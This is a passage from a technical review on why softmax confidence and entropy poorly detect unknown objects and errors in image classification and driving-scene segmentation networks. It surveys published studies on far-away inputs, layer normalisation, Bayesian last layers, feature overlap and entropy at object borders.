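Radial basis functions have not replaced deep networks for images, so Hein and colleagues changed how deep networks are trained. They filled half of each batch with noise images and used a loss that penalised high confidence on them. In a stronger version, they first altered each noise image, by up to 0.3 per pixel value, to make the network as confident as possible.

On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had an average confidence of 82.5% on noise. Plain noise training and the stronger version both cut this to 10%, the minimum for ten classes, without increasing the test error. After the optimiser altered the noise, average confidence was 98.5% with plain noise training but 11.2% with the stronger version.

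The stronger method had mixed results on real photographs. It lowered confidence on house numbers from 80.0% to 26.3%, but left it at 76.4% on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble the training images. Training had reduced the network's confidence on noise and on some images very unlike its training set, but not on new kinds of objects in familiar kinds of photographs. Most unknown objects on a road are new objects in familiar scenes.

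### How far can a camera image go?

The proof relies on multiplying the input by a large enough $\alpha$, but camera pixel values are bounded. If they lie between 0 and 1, an image whose brightest value is 0.5 can be scaled by at most 2 before it leaves the permitted range. A street scene that already contains a white sky or a headlight can't be scaled up at all. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem "does not directly apply" to images for this reason. The theorem also gives no general value for the $\alpha$ at which high confidence sets in.

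They also tested scaled inputs that had been returned to the permitted range. Starting from random noise, they increased $\alpha$ until the network was 99.9% confident, then reduced all values above 1 to 1. The network was still more than 95% confident on 98.7% to 99.9% of the resulting images, depending on the training dataset. Valid images can therefore trigger the failure, but these images are strange. For the CIFAR-10 network, the median $\alpha$ was 8.1, and scaling uniform noise by that much pushes almost nine in ten values to the maximum, which produces a nearly white picture with coloured specks.

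Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) raise a more basic objection in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*. Plots with two input dimensions have shaped the common intuition about softmax confidence. In these plots, the obvious way to create an unfamiliar input is to scale up the values of a familiar one, but an unfamiliar photograph is not just a familiar one with larger values. Pearce et al. even question whether a handwritten digit brightened by such scaling should count as unfamiliar. Similarly, a car in strong sunlight is still a car, so higher confidence there need not be a mistake.

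In this account, confidence depends on how strongly the last layer's features respond. Magnifying an input lengthens its feature vector, which spreads the logits apart. An input without the patterns the filters detect tends to produce a shorter one, which has the same effect as raising the softmax temperature. Apart from the effect of the biases, halving the features would reverse the earlier doubling of the logits and take confidence from 0.9992 back to 0.89.

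To test this idea over a whole input space, Pearce and colleagues shrank handwritten digits to 9 by 9 black-or-white pixels and trained a network on them. They then fed it more than 100 million random patterns. Those it classified with the highest confidence were noisy but had visible features of digits. So within a limited range of pixel values, high-confidence inputs somewhat resembled the training data. Street scenes are much harder, since an unknown object may be dangerous precisely because it resembles one of the 19 classes.

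In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern with larger networks. They used seven image datasets and one text dataset, and the unfamiliar inputs included drawings of familiar classes and corrupted photographs. As inputs became less like the training data, the outputs tended to move towards the best constant guess, which is the single prediction that minimises the training loss when the input is ignored. For a classifier, this guess is the frequency of each class in the training labels. In the networks whose layers they examined, the response to unfamiliar inputs weakened from layer to layer, so the constant biases increasingly determined the output.

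If road made up 40% of the training pixels, a segmentation network's constant guess would be "road" with a confidence of 0.4. If a crate shifted the network's output all the way to that guess, its pixels would be mislabeled, but with confidence low enough to reject. The benchmark results show that many unknown objects don't shift the output nearly that far. Kang and colleagues describe an average tendency and report exceptions, including adversarial inputs. Confidence can also fall and still be much too high if accuracy falls further.

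This last case fits the overconfidence that de Jorge and colleagues found in bad weather. Magnification probably doesn't explain that overconfidence, because fog, one of the conditions they tested, reduces contrast, which is closer to shrinking an input than to magnifying it.

### Does layer normalisation remove the premise?

Transformers usually contain layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a feature vector, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies learned scales and shifts. Before the scaling and shifting, a vector of 512 features always has a length of about $\sqrt{512}$, or 22.6. Multiplying the incoming features by 1,000 makes practically no difference to the result, so the logits no longer grow without limit and the second step of the proof fails. The logits can still grow without limit if a skip connection carries the unnormalised signal around the layer to the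 output.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) points out this consequence and warns that batch normalisation doesn't have it. After training, batch normalisation uses fixed averages from the training set, so it is an affine map, and a large input still produces large features. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) notes that researchers often overstate the scope of the theorem, which is about ReLU networks.

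Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single layer normalisation anywhere in a fully connected network keeps the expected output within a fixed limit for every input. Without one, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. Both results apply to infinitely wide networks that gradient descent has trained to convergence with a squared-error loss. In the paper's experiments with small networks, the standard network continued the trend at the edge of the data as a straight line, while those with layer normalisation levelled off.

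The guarantee depends on the training procedure as well as the architecture. Ziomek and colleagues also show that some networks with layer normalisation have weights that fit the training data equally well but give arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere. The loss doesn't rule out those weights, so the guarantee holds only if gradient descent doesn't reach them.

Limiting the logits also doesn't usefully limit confidence. Suppose the learned scales are 1 and the shifts 0, and the weight vectors of two classes differ by a vector of length 1. The margin between their logits can then reach 22.6, ignoring biases, while a confidence of 0.999 needs a margin of only 9.8. The network needs large margins to be confident on ordinary road, and layer normalisation doesn't restrict them to familiar inputs.

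Segmentation results also suggest that unlimited logit growth is not the main cause of overconfidence in snow and at night. In the bad-weather tests of de Jorge and colleagues, the Segmenter network, a transformer, was almost as badly calibrated as the ResNet-50. Segmenter's normalisation limits logit growth, so it should have been much less overconfident if that growth were the main cause. This is not a controlled test, however, because the two networks differ in many ways besides normalisation.

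### Making the last layer Bayesian

Several groups have repaired far-away confidence itself. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) replace the fixed weights of the last layer with a Gaussian distribution around them. Many different weights fit the training data about equally well, and their predictions diverge as the input moves away. For two classes, the corrected logit difference is approximately

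$$\frac{\mu \cdot h}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\, h^{\top} \Sigma\, h}}$$

where $h$ is the feature vector and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the weights. When $h$ grows, the numerator and the square root both grow in proportion to it, so the ratio levels off and confidence stays below one.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose the slope of 2 has a standard deviation of 1. Confidence then levels off at 0.96 instead of approaching 1. This is still higher than the 0.84 at the edge of the training data, so a threshold would fail as before. The bound limits confidence but does not ensure that unfamiliar inputs score lower than familiar ones.

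In practice, the method often separated noise from familiar images. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and noise scaled by 2,000, average confidence on the noise fell from 98.7% to 17.4%, and AUROC rose from 10.9% to 100%. The method failed on handwritten digits, where confidence on the noise was 99.9%, although using a Gaussian over the weights of all layers lowered this to 55.6%. The proof covers only two classes, but *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) gives a bound for more classes in networks without biases.

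Gains on real unfamiliar images were much smaller. For the same CIFAR-10 classifier, AUROC rose from 95.8% to 96.4% on house numbers and from 91.9% to 92.7% on photographs of rooms.

The same team's *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) explains why the first method stops short of full uncertainty. The variance of the logit grows with the square of the distance from the data, so its standard deviation grows only linearly, as the mean does. The extension adds a term whose variance grows with the cube of the distance, as if the network had infinitely many more ReLUs spread over the space beyond the data. The ratio of the mean to the standard deviation then approaches zero, and the class probabilities approach equality.

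### Ensembles and the limits of distance

Ulmer and Cinà (2020) prove in *Know Your Limits* that averaging several ReLU classifiers generally doesn't make uncertainty grow with distance. They scale a single input feature instead of the whole input and show that, under a condition similar to that of the original theorem, softmax confidence, entropy, the variance between networks, and mutual information all converge to fixed values. This also holds for ensembles and for repeated runs with random units switched off.

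In an ensemble of five networks, for example, each network normally gives all its probability to one class far along the ray. The average confidence is then the share of networks that favor the most common class, which is 1.0 if all five agree and 0.8 if four do. Moving further out doesn't change this value, so it doesn't measure how unfamiliar the input is, though it can indicate high uncertainty if the networks disagree.

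The condition fails along some boundaries between classes. In a test with two-dimensional data, an ensemble trained for greater diversity also did not show the same large areas of constant uncertainty. Ulmer and Cinà were thinking of medical records, where one feature may be a laboratory value with no fixed maximum, whereas in a camera image one feature is one colour value of one pixel. Ulmer and Cinà leave open whether the proof extends to GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers.

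### An extra class that wins far away

Rashid and colleagues add a class for unfamiliar inputs and compute its logit as a positively weighted sum of the squared features. Because the squares grow faster than the ordinary logits, the extra class has the highest logit for almost any input far enough from the training data. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) obtains a guarantee against overconfidence on such distant inputs by combining the classifier with a separate ReLU network that distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

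The table shows the largest probability of any ordinary class under each construction in the one-dimensional example. For the extra-class construction, the two ordinary logits are $x$ and $-x$, and the extra class's logit is $0.1x^2 - 3$.

| Construction | $x = 1$ | $x = 10$ | $x = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReLU network | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Radial basis functions | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
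| Bayesian last layer | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Bayesian with cubic variance | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Extra class with squared features | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

The extra class becomes the top prediction only beyond about $x = 12.4$. At $x = 10$, the network is more confident than at the edge of the data. A guarantee for very distant inputs can leave a wide band of overconfidence closer to the data, which training has to address. Rashid and colleagues therefore train the extra class on 300,000 miscellaneous images.

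### Far-away and realistic inputs fail separately

Their comparison of methods also tests whether overconfidence on far-away inputs has the same cause as failures on realistic ones. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar inputs that CIFAR-10 classifiers accepted when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The far-away inputs are noise scaled by 10,000. The realistic inputs have normal pixel values and consist of two kinds of noise and images from four collections.

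| Method | Far-away inputs accepted (%) | Realistic inputs accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 100.0 | 51.1 |
| Outlier exposure | 100.0 | 11.7 |
| Gaussian mixture fitted to the features | 0.0 | 38.0 |
| Ordinary extra class | 20.0 | 5.7 |
| Extra class with squared features | 0.0 | 6.0 |

Outlier exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain on images outside its classes, removed more than three quarters of the realistic failures while accepting every far-away input. The Gaussian mixture rejected every far-away input but still accepted 38% of the realistic ones. Squaring the features made the extra class reliable far away and left its results on realistic inputs about the same. (The ordinary extra class's 20% is an average over five runs, and its error margin suggests that one run failed completely and four not at all.)

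The theorem explains why being far from the training data isn't enough to make a ReLU network uncertain, and why rescaling its logits can't help. This matters for inputs with no fixed range, but the theorem doesn't explain why DeepLabV3+ confidently labels a tiger as a person, because the tiger's pixel values are ordinary and don't have to be scaled up to produce the error. Pearce and colleagues attribute the failure on standard image-classification tests more to overlap between the features of unfamiliar and familiar inputs than to extrapolation.

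## Do unknown objects look like known ones inside the network?

A segmentation network computes every score for a pixel from that pixel's feature vector. If a crate on the road produced the same vector as a patch of ordinary tarmac, the two would have the same logits, softmax confidence, entropy, max logit and distance from the typical features of each class. No threshold on any of these scores could reject the crate and keep the tarmac. Pearce and colleagues call this feature overlap. It arises before the softmax, in the layers that compute the features, and is not among the four causes that Williams and colleagues list.

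### What the features leave out

The training loss favours only features that help to separate the training classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Separating cats from vehicles does not require features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the network's features for the two animals largely overlapped. The Mahalanobis score, which relies on those features, had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

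Of the 19 Cityscapes classes, only person and rider have heads and legs, so a network can reach a low loss without learning to tell people from other animals. This may be why the network in the Fishyscapes example confidently labeled the tiger "person".

The features can also contain information about an unknown object that the last layer discards. If that layer maps 512 features to 19 logits, the features can change in at least 493 independent directions without changing any logit. A score computed from the features can use those directions, but softmax confidence and max logit can't. *COSTARR* (2025) attributes part of the failure of logit-based scores to this step, because a weight close to zero suppresses the feature it multiplies.

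### Why softmax confidence works at all

Softmax confidence still does better than one might expect. In the image-classification results that Pearce and colleagues collected, its AUROC ranged from 75% to 99%, and methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs typically added only one to five points. Pearce and colleagues attribute this performance to two tendencies of trained networks.

One is even spacing of the classes. Each class has a weight vector in the last layer, and its logit is high when the features point the same way. Under simplifying assumptions, Pearce and colleagues prove that a regularised cross-entropy loss is lowest when the $K$ vectors have equal lengths and spread out evenly, so that the angle $\theta$ between any two satisfies

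$$\cos\theta = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

Spacing the class directions evenly and as far apart as possible puts 120 degrees between each pair for three classes and about 93 degrees for 19. Trained networks came close to this spacing, although related classes, such as breeds of dog, pointed in slightly similar directions. Even spacing leaves more room near the class boundaries, where confidence is low and unfamiliar inputs can fall.

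To test whether this matters, the team fixed the vectors of a small network in several arrangements, trained the remaining layers on three handwritten digits, and used pictures of clothing as unfamiliar inputs. Accuracy was about 99.5% every time, but AUROC was high only when the vectors were evenly spaced or free to train.

The other tendency concerns the features themselves. Besides having shorter feature vectors, unfamiliar inputs rarely show familiar patterns in the usual combination, so their vectors tend to point away from every class direction. Pearce and colleagues combine both effects in a rough formula. With class vectors of length one, a feature vector of length $r$ and an angle $\phi$ to the nearest class vector,

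$$\text{confidence} \approx \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-r\left(\cos\phi + \frac{1}{K-1}\right)}}$$

With 19 classes, it gives these values:

| Pixel | $r$ | $\cos\phi$ | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical familiar pixel | 10 | 1 | 0.9995 |
| Weak features | 5 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Unusual combination | 10 | 0.5 | 0.93 |
| Weak and unusual | 5 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Unknown object with overlapping features | 10 | 1 | 0.9995 |

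In this example, one change alone leaves the confidence above 0.9, so the mechanism works well only when an unknown object's features are both weak and unusual. Some detectors rely on feature length. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) describes one, GHOST, which is based on the intuition that known and unknown inputs differ in feature length even where their directions overlap.

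### Dividing the blame

Pearce and colleagues then measured how much of the failure comes from the softmax and how much from overlap. They trained a separate ResNet18 on each of five image datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. They compared softmax entropy with the density of the last layer's features, which they estimated by fitting a mixture of Gaussians to the training images' features.

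An input scores as unfamiliar by entropy only if it falls closer to a class boundary than nearly all the training data, whereas for the density score, falling outside the training clusters is enough. If density performs better than entropy, they therefore attribute the difference to the softmax. They attribute density's remaining shortfall from a perfect AUROC to overlap between unfamiliar inputs and the training clusters.

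| Training dataset | AUROC, entropy (%) | AUROC, density (%) | Points lost to the softmax | Points lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 96.3 | 99.5 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 88.7 | 98.5 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 90.9 | 93.2 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7 | 89.3 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6 | 82.5 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4 | 92.6 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

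The paper prints the CIFAR-10 figure for overlap as 0.7, but it must be 10.7 to fit both the row and the mean. Another possible cause is that confidence values round to exactly 1 and so tie. This had no effect here, even though it is described as dominant in the table's caption.

The averages combine datasets with different results. The softmax accounts for most of the loss on the two simple greyscale datasets, while overlap accounts for most of it on the three colour-photograph datasets, which are closer to camera images.

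Both shares include other effects. The 4.2 points partly reflect ambiguous training images, to which the network rightly gives low confidence, making unfamiliar images harder to pick out. The 7.4 points include any shortfall in the density model, which the team tuned at length.

Pearce and colleagues' method would overstate the overlap even with a perfect density model. In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow normal distributions centered at 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The density score flags inputs far from 0 on either side and has an AUROC of 85.5%. The best possible score flags only large positive values and reaches 92.1%. Pearce and colleagues' method would attribute the full 14.5-point shortfall from 100% to overlap, although only 7.9 points are unavoidable. But choosing the correct side to flag requires access to the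 unfamiliar inputs.

### How much information remains in the features?

Li and colleagues tested how well a network's features separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They used networks trained on ImageNet, with photographs of other classes as the unfamiliar set. Their "oracle" was a linear classifier trained on the features of both sets, an advantage no real detector has. It still could not fully separate them. Even with the largest network tested, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect. The team calls this error irreducible, which is a little strong, since a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

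Much of the remaining error was avoidable in principle. When the team kept only the feature components that best distinguished a given unfamiliar dataset from familiar data, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than ten points on average. But the components that worked for one dataset made detection worse on others. For a car, this is perhaps more discouraging than overlap itself, because the features may contain the evidence that a crate is not road, with no way to choose the right components in advance.

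*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a similar gap between an oracle and ordinary detectors on other benchmarks. It also reports that one benchmark wrongly included a training class in its unfamiliar set. Correcting this raised an AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911, so an apparent overlap between known and unknown objects is worth checking for errors in the benchmark.

Pretraining might give the network features that training on the 19-class loss doesn't. Pearce and colleagues took an EfficientNet pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned it on one of five specialised datasets (satellite images, cancer images, pets, flowers and beans), and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. Mean AUROC was 99.5% for entropy and 100.0% for density, so there were almost no failures for either cause to explain. But both the network and the datasets differ from those in the first experiment, and telling satellite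 images from pets is easy. The easy task probably explains much of the near-perfect result, because segmentation encoders usually start from ImageNet weights too, and softmax confidence still does badly on unknown objects in street scenes.

### Can softmax entropy express unfamiliarity?

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, are more pessimistic about softmax outputs. They argue that entropy measures data uncertainty and can take any value on unfamiliar inputs. Their proof uses an ensemble. The entropy of the networks' averaged prediction $\bar p$ splits into two parts:

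$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + I$$

The first part is the average entropy of the $M$ individual networks. The second, $I$, is the mutual information, which measures how much their predictions disagree. If two pixels have the same total but the predictions disagree more on one of them, the average entropy must be lower on that pixel. At least one network therefore has lower entropy on that pixel, even though it is less familiar by the ensemble's measure.

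For example, suppose every network in an ensemble assigns a shape in fog a 50% probability of being a pole and 50% of being a person. For a crate, half the networks assign 100% probability to road and the other half assign 100% to wall. The averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.69 nats in both cases. But each network's own prediction has an entropy of 0.69 nats for the shape and zero for the crate, so a car using only one network would accept the label for the crate before the label for the shape.

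To show the effect on images, Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST, which adds ambiguous digits to the usual clear ones. Softmax entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones, but clothing images had entropies spread over the same range as the digits.

They also used the scores to choose which images to label next from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. Accuracy peaked at 50% with softmax entropy, since labelling ambiguous digits did little to improve the network. It reached 70% after 240 labels with feature density.

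All of this is consistent with Pearce and colleagues' measurements. The proof shows that some network in the ensemble must rank such a pair of inputs in the wrong order, but it doesn't show that most networks get most pairs wrong. In Mukhoti and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, softmax entropy had an AUROC of 94.4% on house numbers, compared with 97.9% for density. On ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen to fool classifiers, a ResNet-50 scored 50.7% with entropy and 59.4% with density.

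The dispute is partly about what "capture" means. Pearce and colleagues argue that a network can partly capture epistemic uncertainty, and object that their opponents chose tasks full of ambiguous inputs. Mukhoti and colleagues reply that density also did better in Pearce and colleagues' experiments. Tasks with ambiguous inputs resemble driving more closely, because every street image has many pixels on the borders between classes.

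*Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) lists 17 statements against softmax outputs but adds little to the argument. Many of the statements are reproduced from Pearce and colleagues' appendix, and the paper uses them to motivate an energy-based method without weighing them against each other. One comes from Pearce's doctoral thesis, a year before his study found a partial mechanism. The paper also reports that Mukhoti and colleagues call softmax entropy "inherently inappropriate" for epistemic uncertainty, but their paper, *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, says only that it can be "inconsistent".

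Their practical proposal uses softmax entropy to measure ambiguity and feature density to measure unfamiliarity. The software library *probly* (2026) still implements this division.

Density fails under overlap as well, so Mukhoti and colleagues constrain the features. They want the distance between two feature vectors to stay within fixed multiples of the distance between the two inputs:

$$K_L\, d(x_1, x_2) \;\le\; d\bigl(f(x_1), f(x_2)\bigr) \;\le\; K_U\, d(x_1, x_2)$$

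The lower limit stops different inputs from collapsing onto the same features. Combining skip connections with spectral normalisation, which limits how far each layer can stretch its input, is meant to encourage this. With this combination, the densities of digits and clothing did not overlap, although they had in two older architectures.

However, the distance between two images is a poor measure of how much their differences matter for driving. Brightening a whole Cityscapes image by 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves it about twice as far as changing every pixel of a 5,000-pixel crate by 0.5. A network can therefore satisfy the constraint and still respond more to the brightening than to the crate.

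### Absence of the familiar

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that scores like max logit detect missing familiar features rather than anything new. In one test, they trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes. Images of those classes activated about ten features above a given level, while images of the other four activated about six.

They then traced the effect to individual features by training a classifier on eight kinds of object, showing it seven others, and blurring the objects to see which features responded. In the unknown image with the lowest max logit, weaker responses from features that normally support the predicted class lowered the logit by 6.2, while all other features together lowered it by 1.3. These supporting features accounted for virtually all the variation across 857 unknown images. In the unknown images with the highest max logits,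 feature overlap appeared again, with the supporting features even more active than in an average image of the predicted class.

Hiding a familiar object should therefore make it look unknown. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects, the AUROC of max logit fell from 67.1% to 54.0%. Confidence could drop in the same way for a car half hidden behind a van, and a rejection rule would then withhold a correct label.

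Training on more classes should help because it produces more specific features. With ten known CIFAR-100 classes, adding 80 others during training raised the AUROC for ten unseen classes from 75.7% to 88.6%. Cityscapes makes this possible on a small scale, since its annotators defined 30 classes and the benchmark uses 19.

A result from Dietterich and Guyer appears to contradict Pearce and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, max logit reached an AUROC of 88.3% and the Mahalanobis score only 59.7%, although the Mahalanobis score, like density, uses all the features. The two studies fitted the features differently, but the choice of unfamiliar inputs probably matters more. Pearce and colleagues used whole datasets of another kind, while Dietterich and Guyer held out classes from the same dataset. An unknown object on a road is closer to a held-out class, so the division into 4.2 and 7.4 points may not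 apply to it.

Confident mistakes are also most likely on unknown classes that look like known ones. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, calls this the "familiarity trap". For example, the networks of Angus and colleagues labelled an auto-rickshaw as a car, with about the usual entropy for cars.

### The surroundings of a pixel

All these experiments used networks that classify whole images. Segmentation adds a complication because the features at a pixel also depend on the pixels around it.

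On a grid with an eighth of the image's height and width, each layer of ordinary 3 by 3 filters extends the area a feature vector can depend on by one cell, or 8 pixels, in every direction. After 20 such layers, that area is a square about 320 pixels wide. The 5,000-pixel crate would fill less than 5% of it, and most of the rest might be road. Nearby pixels usually affect the vector more than distant ones, but many networks use a much larger area. PSPNet, for example, adds averages taken over large regions, up to the entire image.

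A grey patch surrounded by road is nearly always road, so a network that uses context makes fewer mistakes in training. But context can also supply the familiar features that an unknown object lacks. Suppose a crate's own appearance adds 1 to the road logit and 2 to the car logit, with zero for every other class. The network's confidence would be 0.27, low enough to reject. If the surrounding road adds another 6 to the road logit, the label becomes road with a confidence of 0.98.

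Dietterich and Guyer predict a version of this problem in whole images, where a familiar object activates the familiar features and hides a novel object beside it. They suggest finding the objects first and scoring each separately.

The evidence from driving images consists mostly of examples. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) shows PSPNet labelling clearly visible obstacles as road. Either context or a resemblance between the obstacles and tarmac could explain this. Context is a less likely explanation for other examples. The tiger standing on a road was labelled as a person, and the pedestrian's shirt in *Fool Me Once* was labelled as sky, a class that is unlikely at the position of a nearby pedestrian.

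A direct test would be to place the same object on road, grass and pavement, or blur everything except the object, and record how the label and confidence change. Such measurements on driving images are hard to find. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Pearce and colleagues' breakdown for a segmentation network either, so the relative importance of the softmax and feature overlap in street scenes has not been measured.

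The overlap between known and unknown objects isn't complete. On Fishyscapes, detectors that used the network's internal features beat softmax confidence by a wide margin, so those features must contain information about unknown objects that the softmax output doesn't show. *Detecting Anomalies in Semantic Segmentation with Prototypes* (2021) compares the direction of each pixel's features with a learned prototype for every class and flags the pixel if even the best match is poor. This method also misses an unknown object if its features match a prototype well.

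Dietterich and Guyer suggest a different kind of evidence, from a detector for interesting content of any sort. If such a detector finds a region that activates few familiar features, the region may contain something new. *Road Obstacle Detection based on Unknown Objectness Scores* (Noguchi, Ohgushi and Yamanaka, 2024) applies a similar idea to roads, using a segmentation network that gives each pixel an anomaly score and an "objectness" score for how much it looks like part of an object. The paper reports that objectness contributed substantially to detection. A crate could then be detected because it looks like an object, even if the network can't identify it. The flooded road that Angus and colleagues' network labelled as road would probably still be missed, because water on a road doesn't look like an object.

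## Why does entropy predict segmentation errors poorly?

Softmax entropy can be high because a pixel is ambiguous between known classes or because it is unlike the training data, and a threshold treats both cases alike. In street images, ambiguous pixels lie mostly along object outlines. Many of the highest-entropy pixels are therefore correctly labelled border pixels, while pixels inside a wrongly labelled region can have low entropy.

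### Every outline has a ridge of entropy

Where road meets sidewalk, interpolating logits between coarse grid cells produces a point where the road and sidewalk logits are equal, and entropy there is at least 0.69 nats. Suppose two neighbouring cells are 8 pixels apart, with the road logit 8 higher than the sidewalk logit in one and 8 lower in the other. Ignoring the other classes, entropy is 0.003 nats at the cells but more than 0.36 nats at each of the three middle pixels.

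The ridge of high entropy along a border appears even if the network places the border exactly right. It marks where the predicted label changes, so a wrongly labelled region can have high entropy around its outline and almost none inside.

Nekrasov, Shen and Reid (2018), in *Diagnostics in Semantic Segmentation*, measured uncertainty in two convolutional networks and found that it fell with distance from the object boundary, both on Cityscapes and on a general photo collection. Smaller objects were also more uncertain on average, which they attribute to the pixels being closer to an edge. For example, every pixel of a distant pedestrian ten pixels wide is within about five pixels of an edge.

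They also sorted the errors by type. An error on Cityscapes counted as a border slip if the predicted class appeared in the annotation within about 10 pixels of the error. Entropy was highest where the network confused similar classes, such as car and truck, and nearly as high for border slips. It was lower where the network confused dissimilar classes, and those mistakes are probably more dangerous for a car.

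In many errors on familiar images, the network only narrowly prefers the wrong class to the right one. For one of the networks, accuracy averaged over the classes was 86.4%, and it rose to 94.8% if the second-most-likely class also counted as correct. By this measure, the right class came second in about 60% of the errors, and entropy has a fair chance of detecting these errors.

Even when a pixel is ambiguous between known classes, entropy imperfectly measures the chance of error. Suppose one pixel has a probability of 0.6 for road, with the rest spread evenly over 18 classes, and another is split evenly between road and sidewalk. If the probabilities are right, the first label is wrong 40% of the time and the second 50%. But the entropies are 1.83 and 0.69 nats, so an entropy threshold would reject the more reliable label first. *On the pitfalls of entropy-based uncertainty for multi-class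 semi-supervised segmentation* (Van Waerebeke, Lodygensky and Dolz, 2022) gives a similar counterexample from medical imaging. This mismatch seems to matter little in street scenes, since entropy and softmax confidence usually detect errors about equally well.

### A confident sky after sunset

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested what happens to these scores as conditions gradually worsen. They trained segmentation networks on midday images from CARLA, a driving simulator. For testing, they lowered the sun in 35 steps to five degrees below the horizon, and separately increased the rain. The test images show the same objects along the same route, so only the light and weather differ. In a second test, they added 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as blur and noise, to Cityscapes images.

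When the sun was lowest, the networks tended to label the entire sky as building. The standard softmax network was uncertain only near object borders and confident across large areas that it had labelled wrongly, including the sky. Dropout, which runs the network several times with random units switched off, gave higher uncertainty in these areas. However, the published uncertainty maps are rescaled for each image, so they show which pixels were more uncertain than others within an image, but not how high the entropy was.

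The paper also compares the scores numerically. An ensemble and dropout were scored by mutual information, the disagreement between networks or runs. The other three methods need only one run:

- SNGP replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, which becomes less certain as the features move away from those seen in training.
- DDU is the feature-density method of Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues.
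- MIR also uses feature density, but it trains the network to reconstruct the image from its features, so that they retain more information.

The table gives the AUROC for separating wrong pixels from correct ones, then a rejection measure that is 100% for a perfect ranking and 0% for a random one. Both pool all levels of shift, including the clean images.

| Score | Corrupted Cityscapes (%) | CARLA, changing light and rain (%) |
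|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 81.5 / 73.7 | 85.4 / 81.8 |
| Dropout | 84.6 / 78.5 | 84.3 / 73.0 |
| Ensemble | 83.5 / 75.1 | 86.3 / 81.2 |
| SNGP | 83.3 / 75.9 | 85.3 / 81.3 |
| MIR | 72.9 / 56.4 | 74.4 / 61.9 |
| DDU | 73.1 / 54.2 | 46.7 / −3.8 |

Softmax entropy did better here than the night-time pictures suggest. It had the best rejection score on CARLA, and no method beat its AUROC there by more than a point. The consistent advantage that Postels and colleagues report for SNGP over softmax entropy holds only on the corrupted Cityscapes images. Dropout looked better than softmax in the dark but ranked errors worse over the whole test. Only 5 of the 36 sun positions are below the horizon, so the pooled scores mostly reflect milder conditions.

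Both methods based on feature density did badly, and DDU was slightly worse than chance on CARLA. The team's explanation is that features also contain information unrelated to whether the label is right. Separating unfamiliarity, which density is meant to measure, from ambiguity doesn't solve the rejection problem by itself, because either can occur with a correct label.

### The evidence in entropy's favour

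*Trusting Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Some and Namboodiri, 2024) reaches a more favourable conclusion. It tests how well simple scores pick out misclassified pixels in published networks, without retraining them. On Cityscapes, entropy had an AUROC of 93.4% with DRN, a small convolutional network, 92.3% with the transformer SegFormer and 85.7% with OneFormer, another transformer. Withholding SegFormer's predictions for the highest-entropy pixels, just over 9% of the total, would remove 83% of its errors.

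Many of the errors lay along object borders, where entropy is high anyway. To test whether simple edge detection would match the errors just as well, the pair applied an ordinary edge filter to the photograph. The filter marked many edges inside objects, where the networks had labelled the pixels correctly, and missed errors in object interiors. Entropy matched the errors much better.

The range of entropy values varied so much between networks and images that Some and Namboodiri chose a new threshold for every image, at the point where the share of flagged pixels changed fastest. Entropy still flagged far more correct pixels than wrong ones. The table shows the results on Cityscapes and on Dark Zurich, a set of night-time street images. The share of wrong pixels is approximate because it is calculated from the published precision, recall and share of flagged pixels.

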